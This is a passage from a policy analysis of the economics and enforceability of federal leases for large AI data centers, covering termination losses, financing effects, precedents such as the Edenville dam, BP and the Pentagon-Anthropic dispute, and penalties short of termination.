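| Value the chips lose while idle | 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Profit lost | 1.8 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| **Total** | **2.0** | **23.5** | **16.0** |

If the lease is terminated before construction, the owner loses an assumed $0.2 billion spent on designs, surveys and permits that it cannot use elsewhere. It can still send the chips it has ordered to another site. Its main loss is the profit it misses during the delay. If the original data center would have opened one year after the termination and the replacement opens two years after it, the owner loses a year of profit on half of the computing.

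The loss is largest just after the site opens, when the owner has paid for everything and recovered almost nothing. Ten years later the buildings are worth half as much, but the owner replaced the first set of chips after six years, so the second set still has two years of value left. If the Army waited until the end of year twelve to terminate the lease, when those chips were due for replacement, there would be no loss from idle chips and the total loss would be about $10 billion.

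The total loss would hardly change if the chips had a shorter life, because the owner would miss the same rent either way. If they lasted only three years, they would lose $9 billion in value a year. But Epoch AI estimates that the site's yearly cost would then rise to about $13 billion, which is more than the rent, so the owner would have no profit to lose.

### The wait for power and the room elsewhere

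Two inputs in the example are especially uncertain: how long the owner waits for a replacement site with power, and how much of its computing it can move in the meantime. For a termination in the first year, the loss in billions of dollars would be:

| Share of the computing that can move at once | One-year wait | Two-year wait | Five-year wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5 | 31.5 | 55.5 |
| Half | 19.5 | 23.5 | 35.5 |
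| 90% | 16.3 | 17.1 | 19.5 |

Each extra year of waiting costs $8 billion if the owner has nowhere to move the chips, and $0.8 billion if 90% of them can move. The loss is at least $15.5 billion however much spare room there is elsewhere, because the owner still loses the buildings and has to clear the site.

A sensible owner would lose less than the table's worst figure of $55.5 billion, which assumes that the owner stores its chips for five years until they are nearly worthless. With no room for them elsewhere, it would sell them instead. If it could sell them at once for their full value, the loss would fall to $33 billion.

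A site that depends on the grid could take five years to start operating. Kohli and colleagues report that projects built in 2022 took five years from requesting a grid connection to starting operations, compared with less than three in 2008. Construction can be faster where power is available. Epoch AI found that builders of the large sites it tracked in 2025 took between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach one gigawatt.

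The owner could shorten the wait by moving the gas turbines to the next site. It would still need a gas supply and an air permit there, and Kohli and colleagues describe such permits as a major obstacle in many places.

Spare data center space was scarce in 2026. Van Nieuwerburgh notes that many existing data centers cannot supply the power and cooling that modern AI equipment needs without extensive changes. Renting computing with the chips included was also hard. Nishball, Cheang and Fong (2026), in *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity*, knew of only a few cloud companies still offering one-year contracts in July, and some of those wanted up to the full price in advance. A one-gigawatt tenant looking for space that month would probably have faced the situation in the first or second row of the table.

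### When the loss would be small

A large developer could get close to the last row because it keeps opening new buildings. It could put the chips from the Army site into the next building to open and delay buying the chips it had planned for that building. If it had also rented the Army site's building instead of owning it, it would not lose the $15.5 billion either. If it moved 90% of its chips at once and the rest two years later, it would lose about $1.6 billion.

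The loss depends heavily on how much capacity the developer has at other sites, which can change quickly. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect SpaceX to have about 2 gigawatts of computing at the end of 2026 and to build roughly 10 more in 2027. A one-gigawatt site would be half of SpaceX's capacity at the start of 2027 and less than a tenth at the end. The forecast may be too optimistic, but even if SpaceX built only half as much that year, the site's share would fall to about a seventh.

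Some developers already depend on computing they could lose at short notice. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, and either company can end the deal with 90 days' notice, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). According to the securities filing quoted in Willison (2026), the capacity is at the two Colossus sites, where SpaceX also trains competing models. Anthropic evidently considered this risk acceptable for part of its computing. A federal lease that the Army could end after a 90-day cure period would give a tenant at least as much warning.

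A developer with enough other sites might therefore accept termination. If complying with a safety obligation meant holding back a valuable model for several months, losing $1.6 billion could cost less than complying.

### Who would bear the loss

So far, one company has owned everything in the example. At most federal sites, a builder would sign the lease and borrow most of the construction cost, and someone else would own the chips. Suppose the builder has set up a separate company for the project, with no other assets and no guarantee from its parent. That company has spent $17 billion on the buildings and the gas plant, including $13.6 billion (80%) that it borrowed. Nishball and colleagues report that lenders usually advance 70% to 80% of the value of AI chips. This example uses the top of that range for the buildings and gas plant.

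If the frontier developer rents the building and installs its own chips, it owns the equipment it can remove. If it instead rents computing from a cloud operator that leases the building, it owns nothing at the site. Measured AI's *Neoclouds* describes a project of this kind in Ward County, Texas. Ionic Digital owns the building and leases it to the cloud operator Nscale, which is installing about 104,000 Nvidia chips to provide computing to Microsoft.

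The table divides the first-year loss of $23.5 billion in both cases, again assuming a two-year wait and room elsewhere for half the chips.

| Billions of dollars | Developer owns the chips | Cloud operator owns the chips |
|---|---|---|
| Lessee (the builder) | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Builder's lenders | 11.6 | 11.6 |
| Cloud operator | Not involved | 8.0 |
| Frontier developer | 8.0 | Loss of access |
| **Total** | **23.5** | **23.5, plus the cost of lost access** |

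The builder loses the $3.4 billion of its own money it invested and pays $0.5 billion to clear the site. Its lenders can sell the turbines for $2 billion but have no security for the remaining $11.6 billion. In both cases, the builder and its lenders lose about two-thirds of the total, even if the developer caused the breach.

The cloud operator's $8 billion loss consists of idle chips and lost profit. If it cannot absorb that loss, it may default on its own loans, and the banks that financed the chips would lose money too. Those banks would be better protected than the builder's bank, because they could take the chips and sell them.

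Losing access could cost the developer nothing if it found the same computing elsewhere at the usual price, but it could cost a lot in a tight market. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues put the price of large amounts of computing available within months at up to $50 billion per gigawatt a year. At that price, renting the missing half-gigawatt for two years would cost $38 billion more than the usual rent, which is more than everyone else's losses combined.

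A developer might even pay it, because the same analysts calculate that OpenAI and Anthropic can earn over $100 billion a year from a gigawatt by selling access to their models. But that figure comes from a simulation of chips serving paying customers and excludes the cost of training the models. A developer that used the site for training would not lose those sales immediately, although its next model might be delayed.

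The builder can shift some of its loss to the developer by contract. It could require the developer to repay the $15.5 billion if the developer's carelessness led the Army to end the lease. For example, if the Army ended the lease because the developer had left model weights on an open server, the developer would owe that sum and lose access to the data center. The builder would also want a guarantee from the developer's parent company.

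Without such a contract, the Army's threat to terminate would mostly put pressure on companies that had never worked on the model. An agency that wants the lease to influence the developer should therefore review the contract between the builder and the developer before signing the lease.

### What a termination clause costs if nobody uses it

The builder's lenders would lose $11.6 billion if the Army ended the lease in the first year, so they would charge for that risk from the start. The yearly charge would be roughly the loss multiplied by the chance of termination that year. At a 1% chance, the lenders would charge about $116 million a year, which would add 0.85 percentage points to the interest rate on the $13.6 billion loan. At a 0.1% chance, they would charge about $12 million. These probabilities are illustrative, and the charge would fall as the builder repaid the loan.

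The builder would try to recover the extra interest through the rent, so the developer would pay for the clause even if the Army never used it. The effect depends on what the developer is renting. An extra $116 million a year is about 1% of the $12 billion yearly value of the computing, but it is a large part of the rent for a building. Measured AI gives the base rent at Ward County as $65 per kilowatt a month, or $780 million a year for a gigawatt, and the clause would add 15% to that. The builder in the example would probably have to charge a higher rent, since $780 million a year would take about 18 years to repay $14 billion even without interest.

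Lenders charge AI companies less when a dependable contract backs the loan. The cloud company CoreWeave paid 5.9% interest on part of an $8.5 billion loan backed by a contract with Meta, while its unsecured bonds yielded about 10%, according to Nishball and colleagues. They calculate that a similar rise in financing costs would cut a cloud company's pre-tax profit margin from 14.8% to 5.4%.

On the builder's $13.6 billion loan, the difference between the two CoreWeave rates would add about $560 million a year in interest. A narrow safety clause would probably add far less, because CoreWeave's bondholders worry about risks to the whole company, not just the end of one contract. A lease that the Army could revoke at will would add an amount closer to $560 million.

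Higher interest also reduces how much the builder can borrow. Nishball and colleagues say that banks lending against chips want a project's yearly cash to be at least 1.3 times its loan payments. If a bank applied the same test to a building that earns $1.3 billion a year after expenses, the builder could pay up to $1 billion a year on its loan. Over 15 years, those payments would support a loan of about $9.8 billion at 5.9% interest, but only about $9.2 billion at 6.9%. The builder would have to supply the $0.6 billion difference itself or raise it from investors, who usually expect a higher return than a bank.

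Some lenders would refuse to lend rather than charge more. Nishball and colleagues found that lenders had little interest in AI computing projects without a five-year contract backed by a financially strong company. Kohli and colleagues report that contracts with data center customers must now be acceptable to banks, so aggressive termination rights have given way to more balanced ones. Commercial tenants hold those rights, but lenders have also resisted the military's power to revoke leases.

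Bank of America Institute's *Can the AI buildout keep building?* (2026) also reports that by August 2026 investors were demanding higher interest on some AI-related debt, and predicts that projects with stronger contracts will find financing more easily. A termination clause might therefore add more to a developer's borrowing costs in a lease signed in 2027 than it would have in 2025.

The clause would add less to financing costs if it let the Army remove only the frontier developer and leave the builder's lease in place, rather than end the whole lease. The bank would still have the land and buildings as security. It would lose some rent while the builder looked for another tenant, but the search might be short in a market like 2026's. More of the loss would fall on the company that trains the model.

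## Would the government carry out a threat to terminate?

The government probably would not end the lease of a working data center over a breach that few people knew about. It would have more reason to do so before construction or after a public disaster. Federal agencies have sometimes punished companies severely for unsafe conduct, but slowly. One took 14 years to revoke a dam owner's license, and another suspended BP from new contracts more than two years after a fatal oil spill. In 2026 the Pentagon acted against the frontier developer Anthropic within days, but over contract terms the company had refused, not unsafe conduct.

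### When a penalty deters

A company that broke its lease whenever it paid to do so would compare the gain with the penalty it could expect. The penalty deters it when:

> chance of detection × chance of enforcement × loss > gain from the breach

Suppose termination would cost the company $20 billion, a little less than the first-year loss in the earlier example. Suppose also that the Army has a 50% chance of discovering the breach and, if it does, a 5% chance of ending the lease. The expected penalty is then 0.5 × 0.05 × $20 billion, or $0.5 billion. The 5% is an assumption, because no agency is known to have faced this decision over an AI lease.

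An expected penalty of $0.5 billion should stop the company from skimping on access controls to save $100 million. It would not persuade the company to hold back a new model for government tests if the delay cost $2 billion in profit. The threat would do that only if the chance of enforcement were above 20%.

The $20 billion figure also assumes that one company bears the whole loss. In the earlier example, a frontier developer that owned only the chips lost $8 billion, and one with plenty of room at other sites lost about $1.6 billion. The table shows how likely enforcement must be for the expected penalty to equal the gain, still assuming a 50% chance of detection.

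| Gain from the breach | If termination costs $20 billion | If it costs $8 billion | If it costs $1.6 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.1 billion | 1% | 2.5% | 12.5% |
| $0.5 billion | 5% | 12.5% | 62.5% |
| $2 billion | 20% | 50% | Not even certain enforcement deters |
| $5 billion | 50% | Not even certain enforcement deters | Not even certain enforcement deters |

Better inspections can raise the expected penalty only so far. If the Army discovered every breach but ended the lease in only 5% of cases, a company that stood to lose $20 billion would face an expected penalty of $1 billion. If the Army ended the lease in 20% of the cases it discovered, the expected penalty would be $2 billion, even if it missed half the breaches.

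The formula leaves out some factors that help the government. A builder may fear even a small chance of termination if it would lead to bankruptcy. A breach that continues for years also gives inspectors several chances to find it. If they have a 50% chance of finding it each year, only one breach in eight stays hidden for three years.

It also assumes that companies break their promises on purpose. Developers already want to protect their model weights from theft, so many security failures would result from carelessness. A distant threat of losing the lease may do little to stop an engineer from leaving a server open, but it may persuade managers to pay for more security checks.

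### What termination would cost the government

Ending a lease would hurt the government too, and most of the costs would come before any benefit.

If the Army ran logistics or intelligence software on its share of the computing at Fort Bliss or Dugway, ending the lease would cut off its own access, and moving the software elsewhere might take months. The base could also lose its backup electricity if the lessee owned the power plant.

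The Army would lose the rent until it found another tenant. Under the leasing statute, at least half of the cash rent generally goes to the base that leased the land, so the local commander would notice the loss. The nearby county would lose jobs, especially if the Army acted during construction, when a data center employs the most people. The county's representatives in Congress would probably object.

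The builder and its bank would have billions of dollars at stake, so they would probably sue even if their case was weak. The Army would need to prove the breach, which might mean revealing how it had learned of a theft. If it lost, it would owe damages for wrongful termination.

Officials would also worry about foreign competitors. If the site held a tenth of a developer's computing capacity, closing it could delay the next model, and the developer would argue that the delay helped China. That argument would be weaker if the breach had let a foreign government copy the weights, because poor security would have helped the competitor more than a delay would.

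The main benefit to weigh against these costs might be the warning to other lessees. Suppose ending the lease costs the government a total of $2 billion. If the government has nine other similar leases, the warning justifies that cost if it improves security at each of those sites by an amount worth about $220 million. If it has only one other lease, the improvement there must be worth the full $2 billion. With so few AI leases signed or close to signing in 2026, the warning would reach few other lessees.

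Much of that benefit would also arrive during later presidencies, while the administration that ended the lease would face the lawsuits and the lost jobs.

### Bargaining before and after construction

Economists call it a hold-up problem when one side makes an investment that is worth much less outside the deal and the other side then uses this to demand better terms. Data centers are exposed to this problem because the builder cannot move the buildings.

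The government has the most leverage before construction, because it controls the land and does not yet rely on the computing. If the builder's tenant refuses to sign a security agreement, the Army can decline to sign the lease and offer the site to someone else. This threat works only if another company wants the site. At Arnold Air Force Base, none of the potential lessees planned to submit a proposal, so a threat to choose another company would not have been credible.

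After construction, an official could threaten to find a default unless the builder accepted a higher rent or safety duties that were never in the lease. This risk gives builders and banks another reason to insist on long cure periods and narrow grounds for termination.

The lessee also gains leverage over the government once the Army depends on the site for computing or backup power. It can miss a deadline for a security upgrade and ask for more time, knowing that the Army would find it hard to end the lease.

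Suppose an inspector finds in the first year of operation that the developer has not encrypted its model weights. Fixing this would cost $300 million, mostly because the developer would have to pause a training run. Termination would cost the companies $23.5 billion and the government $2 billion. Both sides would prefer almost any agreement to termination, so they would negotiate. If the developer believed the threat, it would fix the problem quickly at its own expense. If it didn't, it might insist on another year and only a partial fix.

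Renegotiation can be good for safety, because the developer encrypts the weights and the Army keeps its right to inspect. But a developer that expects to renegotiate has less to fear from a breach. If the settlement only requires what the developer had already promised, the developer pays no penalty and gains from the delay. If the Army instead made the developer pay $1 billion for every breach it found, the expected penalty at 50% detection would be $0.5 billion, the same as if each detected breach carried a 5% chance of losing $20 billion.

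### Fourteen years of extensions at Edenville

FERC, the federal energy regulator, also licenses private hydroelectric dams, and it spent years trying to make the owner of Michigan's Edenville Dam fix a safety problem. The dam, built in the 1920s, could generate 4.8 megawatts, about 0.5% of the power of a one-gigawatt data center. Its spillways, which release floodwater, could handle only about half of the probable maximum flood, the worst that experts considered reasonably possible there.

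FERC's *Order Revoking License* (2018) gives the history. FERC staff told the previous owner to increase the spillway capacity in January 1999. Boyce Hydro took over the license in June 2004 and said it would build a new spillway that year. In February 2005, after Boyce missed a deadline for a flood study, FERC warned Boyce that continued violations could lead to fines or the loss of its license.

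FERC then repeatedly extended Boyce's deadline for finishing construction, first to December 2008 and later to October 2009. Boyce said it did not have the money, and FERC gave it more time to save some. In 2014 FERC accepted a smaller upgrade as a temporary measure, but Boyce missed those deadlines too.

In June 2017 FERC ordered Boyce to comply, and in November it ordered the company to stop generating electricity. An appeals court partly suspended the second order in February 2018, so Boyce could sell power again. Residents' associations, supported by a congressman, Michigan's attorney general and two county boards, asked FERC to wait while they looked for a public or nonprofit owner. FERC revoked the license on September 10, more than 13 years after its first warning, saying, "We do not often revoke a license". In January 2019 it refused to reconsider because the transfer to a new owner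 was still speculative, according to Troutman Energy Report (2019).

Boyce had argued that losing the license would remove the income it needed for repairs and leave Michigan with the problem. FERC answered that revocation could not harm public safety, because the state already regulated over 1,000 dams. But Michigan required a dam of this kind to handle only half of the probable maximum flood.

Fifteen days after the order, the state took over. Within three days of the order, it had asked for FERC's records, but it did not have them until about four months later, according to the Michigan Court of Claims' *Opinion and Order on Liability* (2026). In the meantime, two state engineers visited the dam and judged it in "fair structural condition".

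Part of the dam collapsed on May 19, 2020, after heavy rain, and the flood destroyed another dam downstream. Nobody is known to have died, but House (2022) reported that the floods caused more than $200 million in property damage and forced over 10,000 people to evacuate.

*Investigation of Failures of Edenville and Sanford Dams* (France, Alvi and colleagues, 2022) found that the collapse happened because loose, wet sand in the embankment suddenly lost its strength. Nobody had analyzed that section's stability, partly because engineers had focused on whether water could flow over the top. The loss of the license did not directly cause the collapse, but a larger spillway would have kept the lake lower and almost certainly prevented it.

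France and colleagues concluded that revocation "did not reduce the risks" from the dam. Each of FERC's enforcement options would have cut the income of an owner that already could not afford a $5 million to $10 million upgrade. FERC could order the owner to open the dam and drain the lake only in an emergency. The investigators judged that revocation had made the dam somewhat less safe overall, House reported. Revocation stopped Boyce from releasing water through the powerhouse, which might have lowered the lake by up to 0.8 feet. The investigators could not tell whether lowering the lake would have saved the dam, but thought in hindsight that FERC should have kept the license in place and worked out a repair plan with local residents.

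Judging by Edenville, a federal agency may eventually carry out its threat, even over local objections, but doing so can end the agency's oversight without removing the danger. If the Army ended a lease because a developer protected its model weights badly, the developer could move them to a private data center that the Army had no right to inspect. The lease could preserve some oversight by keeping the duty to report thefts in force after termination for any model trained at the site.

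The comparison is less useful for estimating how long an agency would wait. FERC granted many of the extensions because Boyce said it was short of money, and a frontier developer could seldom give that excuse for failing to encrypt a file. But the Army would have much more to lose than FERC did. The federal government did not depend on the dam's 4.8 megawatts, and FERC still took 14 years to act against Boyce.

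### BP after the Deepwater Horizon disaster

BP lost access to new federal contracts only after a subsidiary agreed to plead guilty over the deaths of 11 people in the *Deepwater Horizon* explosion. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) suspended BP in November 2012, more than two years after the explosion, citing a "lack of business integrity", according to GBH (2012). Earlier that month, BP had agreed to the guilty plea and to pay $4 billion in criminal penalties. EPA called suspension standard practice when a criminal case raises doubts about a contractor.

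BP sued over its exclusion from federal contracts, and a coalition of business groups asked the court to declare the exclusion unlawful, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce. BP and EPA settled in March 2014. EPA had suspended 25 BP entities, and a five-year agreement made them eligible for contracts again, Oil & Gas Journal's *EPA lifts post-Macondo contract suspension in agreement with BP* (2014) reported. The agreement required BP to improve its safety and ethics practices and to pay for yearly reviews by an independent auditor.

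The agreement came just before a federal sale of oil leases. Within a week BP had won 24 tracts with bids totaling $41.6 million (Scuiletti, 2014, *BP wins two dozen oil bids after EPA lifts ban*). The timing suited both sides, since BP wanted the leases and the government wanted bidders, but it doesn't show that the sale caused the settlement.

The suspension applied to new business and left BP's existing contracts and leases in place, so it avoided many of the problems that termination would have caused. The government did not have to replace a supplier in the middle of a contract, and BP did not have to abandon a working oil field. After 16 months, the government lifted the suspension in return for five years of monitoring. A breach of an AI lease might lead to a similar renegotiation.

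An AI developer whose weights were stolen might face no criminal charge, so an agency would have a weaker basis for suspending it. BP's misconduct was also exceptionally visible, because the explosion killed workers on the rig and oil flowed into the Gulf for months. EPA (2014) lists earlier convictions of BP companies, in 2007 under the Clean Water Act and in 2009 under the Clean Air Act, which the same agreement also resolved. Yet the government suspended 25 entities only after the Gulf disaster. If it treated AI lessees similarly, a series of small security failures might bring little response until one caused serious public harm.

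### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the Pentagon acted much faster and more broadly against Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, after the company refused to let the military use Claude without two limits. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes the events in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

Defense agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. The usage policy for military customers prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These prohibitions were contractual promises that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce. That fall the Pentagon asked for a new term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two, partly because it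 thought Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons.

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the term. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products could expose the military to spying or sabotage. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude without the limits. The court observed that the threats were inconsistent, because the second treated Anthropic as essential to national security. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said the department had many other vendors.

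At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump announced that every federal agency would stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth barred defense contractors from doing business with the company, and he made the formal designation on March 3. The Pentagon then canceled its contracts with Anthropic and began removing Claude from its systems, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

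Even so, the Pentagon kept some ties with Anthropic. It wanted Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months, and Anthropic told the court that this was hard to reconcile with calling the company a risk. The two sides also continued to exchange draft contract terms, and after the ban the Pentagon wrote that "we are very close here".

The case went to two courts because the Pentagon had used two statutes.

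| Date | Court | Result |
|---|---|---|
| April 8, 2026 | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. | Refused to suspend one designation while the case continued |
| August 27, 2026 | Federal district court in California | Ruled against the government on the other designation and the wider ban |
| September 25, 2026 | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. | Upheld the first designation by two votes to one |
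| October 13, 2026 | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. | Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case |

In August the California court held that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for criticizing it. It also found that the government had given the company no fair chance to respond and that the designation broke the governing statute. The judge accepted that the Pentagon could choose another AI supplier, but not that it could impose such broad penalties. According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), the government would probably appeal.

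The Washington court was more deferential. In April it refused to suspend the designation, weighing financial harm to one company against judges managing the military's supply of AI during an active conflict. In September Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority" under the supply-chain law or the Constitution. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the court found "ample support" for the label. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

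As of November 20, the full court had not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the court to agree to a rehearing because it had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. The September ruling stands until the full court acts. The August ruling does not remove the designation because it concerned a different statute.

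The dispute is good evidence that the government will harm a frontier developer even when it values the developer's product. Officials gave Anthropic three days and accepted the trouble of replacing Claude. Anthropic told the Washington court that the designation could cost it contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars.

The government's punishment of Anthropic is much weaker evidence that it would punish unsafe conduct. It punished the company for refusing to remove limits that the company considered necessary for safety. Anthropic had not lost any model weights or hidden an incident.

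The Pentagon was also Anthropic's customer, not its landlord, so it could turn to other AI companies without leaving a data center empty or wiping out a bank's collateral. Replacing the lessee of a one-gigawatt site would be harder because the next company would need enough money and chips to take over the site.

Punishing companies for reasons unrelated to safety can even weaken deterrence, because a company gains less by obeying if it might lose its lease anyway. In the first calculation, a lessee that breached a safety obligation had a 2.5% chance of losing $20 billion. Suppose a lessee that met every obligation still had a 1% chance of losing its lease in a political dispute, while the chance for a lessee in breach stayed at 2.5%. Breaching would then add only 1.5 percentage points to the risk, and the expected penalty for breaching would fall from $0.5 billion to $0.3 billion.

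A developer that wanted to limit military use of its models might also avoid federal land, for fear that the Army would use the lease against it. The August ruling offers some protection, because the developer could claim unlawful retaliation if the Army ended the lease shortly after the developer criticized the administration. Officials who wanted to terminate a lease over a real safety breach would therefore be wise to document the breach before any public argument began.

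### The best case that the threat is credible

A threat to terminate is most credible early in the lease. Suppose the lease gives the builder six months to deliver a security agreement signed by its tenant, and the tenant refuses. Construction has not started, the Army uses none of the computing, and another company wants the site, so the government would lose little more than time by ending the lease.

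No model weights would be at the site yet, so early breaches would mostly involve agreements and disclosures. The builder might submit its security plan late or conceal an investor. An agency can prove such breaches more easily than the theft of weights. It also has good reason to be strict, because a company that ignores its first deadlines may well ignore later ones.

The threat is more believable early on, but termination then costs the companies less, about $2 billion in the earlier example. If the chance of detection is 50%, a 50% chance of enforcement would make the expected penalty $0.5 billion, the same as for a working site worth $20 billion with a 5% chance of enforcement.

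Spare computing elsewhere would also make a threat to terminate more credible, because the Army could move its work. Hegseth's remark about other vendors suggests that officials think about this. But if the developer has the spare computing, it can move too and loses little. The threat is strongest when competing companies have room for the Army's work and the developer in breach has nowhere else to train.

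A public incident could lead the government to terminate even when the site is working. If criminals used weights stolen from an Army base to attack hospitals, Congress would ask why the Army was still renting land to the company responsible. Doing nothing would then be politically damaging, and a new president could blame the lease on the previous one. BP's suspension also followed a public disaster.

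A developer deciding how much to spend on security would still discount that possibility, because most breaches don't lead to a disaster. If a breach had a 3% chance of causing one, the Army then had a 50% chance of ending the lease, and losing the lease would cost the developer $20 billion, the expected penalty for a breach would be $300 million.

The three conditions could occur together. Suppose someone steals a model from a developer's private data center while the developer's building on an Army base is half finished. The lease covers the developer's security at all its sites, the theft is in the news, and a competitor offers to finish the building. The Army might well end the lease then.

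### The best case that it is not

Most breaches would be different, and the developer would often cure them in time. If it missed the deadline by a few weeks, few Army officials would choose to put $23.5 billion of other companies' money at risk over a problem that was nearly fixed.

The builder and its lenders, who would bear most of that loss, may not have known about the breach. They would have a strong case for sympathy in Congress, and the Army would need similar banks to finance its other sites. The developer would know all this when deciding how seriously to take a notice of default.

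The Air Force waited five years to end the unpaid lease at Kirtland, even though the lessee had no working business to disrupt and no technical excuse to offer. A developer with a plausible explanation for a security failure could probably expect at least as much patience.

Termination could also undermine safety, because the Army would lose its inspection rights and the reports it receives, while the developer would keep the model. FERC lost its authority over Edenville in the same way. An official concerned about safety might therefore have a stronger reason to keep the lease in place than one concerned only about rent.

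For a working data center, the argument that the government would not carry out its threat seems stronger than the argument that it would. The main evidence to the contrary is how quickly the government acted against Anthropic, but in that case the administration was defending its own authority over military AI. Officials might be less determined to act over an unencrypted file.

An agency could make its threat to terminate more believable by reducing what it would lose. The Army is entitled to part of the site's computing, but it could avoid using it for work that it cannot quickly move elsewhere. It could also agree with the lender in advance on how another company would take over the building. If that company could start work within weeks, the Army, the county and the lender would lose much less when the lease ended.

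## Which penalties short of termination could be enforced?

An agency could impose financial penalties or delays on a developer while the data center keeps running. The easiest penalty to enforce would probably be a charge for each day a security failure goes uncorrected, backed by a bank's promise to pay. Two federal programs already use penalties short of termination. One fined T-Mobile $60 million for failing to protect sensitive data, and the other withheld about 90% of the possible yearly fee from the contractor at a nuclear weapons laboratory. But an agency would have to limit the sums it sets in a lease, because courts refuse to enforce a sum that punishes a breach instead of compensating for it.

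### Starting with a warning

Officials can use a small penalty more readily than termination because it causes less disruption. An Army official who charges a developer $250,000 for a late repair does not have to find a new tenant or put a bank's loan at risk. If the official was wrong, the Army can refund the money.

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite advised regulators to begin with persuasion and turn to harsher measures only if a company does not respond. They pictured these measures as a pyramid, with persuasion at the base because regulators use it most, then warnings and fines, and the loss of a license at the top. The regulator moves back down when the company cooperates. The Western Area Power Administration's surcharges, which rise from 10% to 30%, follow a similar pattern.

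The main criticism of gradual escalation is that it suits repeated minor violations better than rare disasters. Robert Baldwin and Julia Black argued in 2008 that a regulator dealing with a potentially catastrophic risk may have to start near the top of the scale of penalties. A warning letter, for example, would not stop a theft of model weights already under way. Baldwin and Black also noted that competition can influence a company more than its regulator does, which may well be true of developers racing to release the next model.

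The penalty at the top of the pyramid must also be credible. In the earlier example, pausing a training run to encrypt the weights would cost a developer $300 million. Suppose the lease charges $250,000 a day until the developer does so, which comes to about $91 million a year. A developer that expected no harsher penalty could pay for more than three years before the total exceeded the cost of pausing.

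### Six tools

The table shows how six smaller penalties and controls might work in an AI lease. The agency would have to write each one into the lease or into a direct agreement with the developer.

| Tool | What would trigger it | Who would decide | How soon it would work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed daily sum | A breach that continues after the cure period | The official who manages the lease | The day after the cure period ends |
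| Letter of credit | Failure to pay a sum that is due | The same official, by a written demand to the bank | About a week |
| Refusal of the next phase of land | An unresolved breach when the lessee asks to expand | The official who approves leases | Only when the lessee wants more land |
| Suspension of training | A concealed breach, or refusal to admit evaluators | A senior official, on a monitor's report | Hours or days |
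| Independent monitor | Signing the lease, or a first serious breach | The agency approves the monitor and the developer pays | Weeks to appoint, then continuous |
| Takeover of site security | An immediate danger that the developer cannot or will not fix | The head of the agency | Hours, if a trained team is ready |

A daily sum suits a continuing failure, such as missing encryption or an overdue audit, but not a theft, which may be over in an hour. The developer could dispute when the breach began or ended, or argue that the sum is an unlawful penalty.

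A letter of credit is a bank's promise to pay the agency when the agency presents certain documents, even if the developer objects. The Army would be paid first and the developer would have to sue to get the money back, whereas without a letter the Army might have to sue for payment. The developer could ask a court to block payment, but would generally have to show fraud or forgery. The developer could also let the letter expire, so the lease should allow the Army to draw the full amount if the bank has not renewed the letter a month beforehand. If the bank charged 1% a year, a $75 million letter would cost the developer $750,000 a year.

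The government can refuse a builder more land more easily than it can take land back, because nobody has yet built on the additional land or lent money against it. Suppose the Army leases 300 acres and gives the builder an option on another 300, which the builder can use only if it has no unresolved safety breach. The Army could then refuse the second phase without disturbing the first. The phased lease under negotiation at Savannah River could include such a term. The builder could resist by expanding on private land or by challenging the finding of a breach. Refusal also stops being a penalty once the builder has all the land it wants.

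Suspending training would stop work on new models, but hospitals, businesses and other customers could keep using existing ones. In the earlier example, a one-gigawatt site earned $12 billion a year from its computing, or about $33 million a day. If half the site was training models, a two-week suspension would idle about $230 million worth of computing. The developer could reduce that loss by using the chips to run existing models for customers (inference), but it would still lose two weeks of training.

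A developer could get around a suspension of training by moving the run elsewhere, as it could with a power cut. It could also dispute what counts as training, because some training methods have the model produce many answers, much as it does for customers. The monitor would need to see records of what each group of chips was doing. A suspension also does little about exposed weights, since the site still needs them for inference. It fits better when a developer refuses to let evaluators test its next model.

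An independent monitor mainly provides evidence for the other penalties. Because the developer pays the monitor, one that hopes for more work may be reluctant to report unfavorable findings. The agency could choose the monitor, have the developer pay the fee into a separate account, and forbid the developer to dismiss the monitor without the agency's consent. The developer might still withhold files as trade secrets, so the agreement should make withholding them a separate breach.

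Taking over site security is the most intrusive tool on the list. The Army already guards its bases and could easily put its own guards on the doors. Controlling the computers would be much harder. A government team unfamiliar with the system might interrupt service or cause a leak, and the developer would object to giving officials access to the model weights, its most valuable files. The Army could ask instead for the power to cut the site's outside network connections and cancel remote access for up to 72 hours. That would stop most copying over the network without requiring government staff to open the weights.

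### When a court would refuse to enforce a fixed sum

Federal courts enforce liquidated damages if the harm from a breach is hard to estimate and the sum was a reasonable forecast of it when the parties signed. They do not enforce a penalty, meaning a sum far out of proportion to any harm the parties could have expected.

A company that breaches a contract has to prove that the sum is a penalty, and it seldom succeeds. The Federal Circuit's *DJ Manufacturing Corporation v. United States* (1996) concerned 283,695 field packs the Army ordered for troops in the 1991 Gulf War. The contract reduced the price of each late pack by one-fifteenth of 1% per day. The company missed several deadlines, and the government withheld $663,267, about 8% of the total price.

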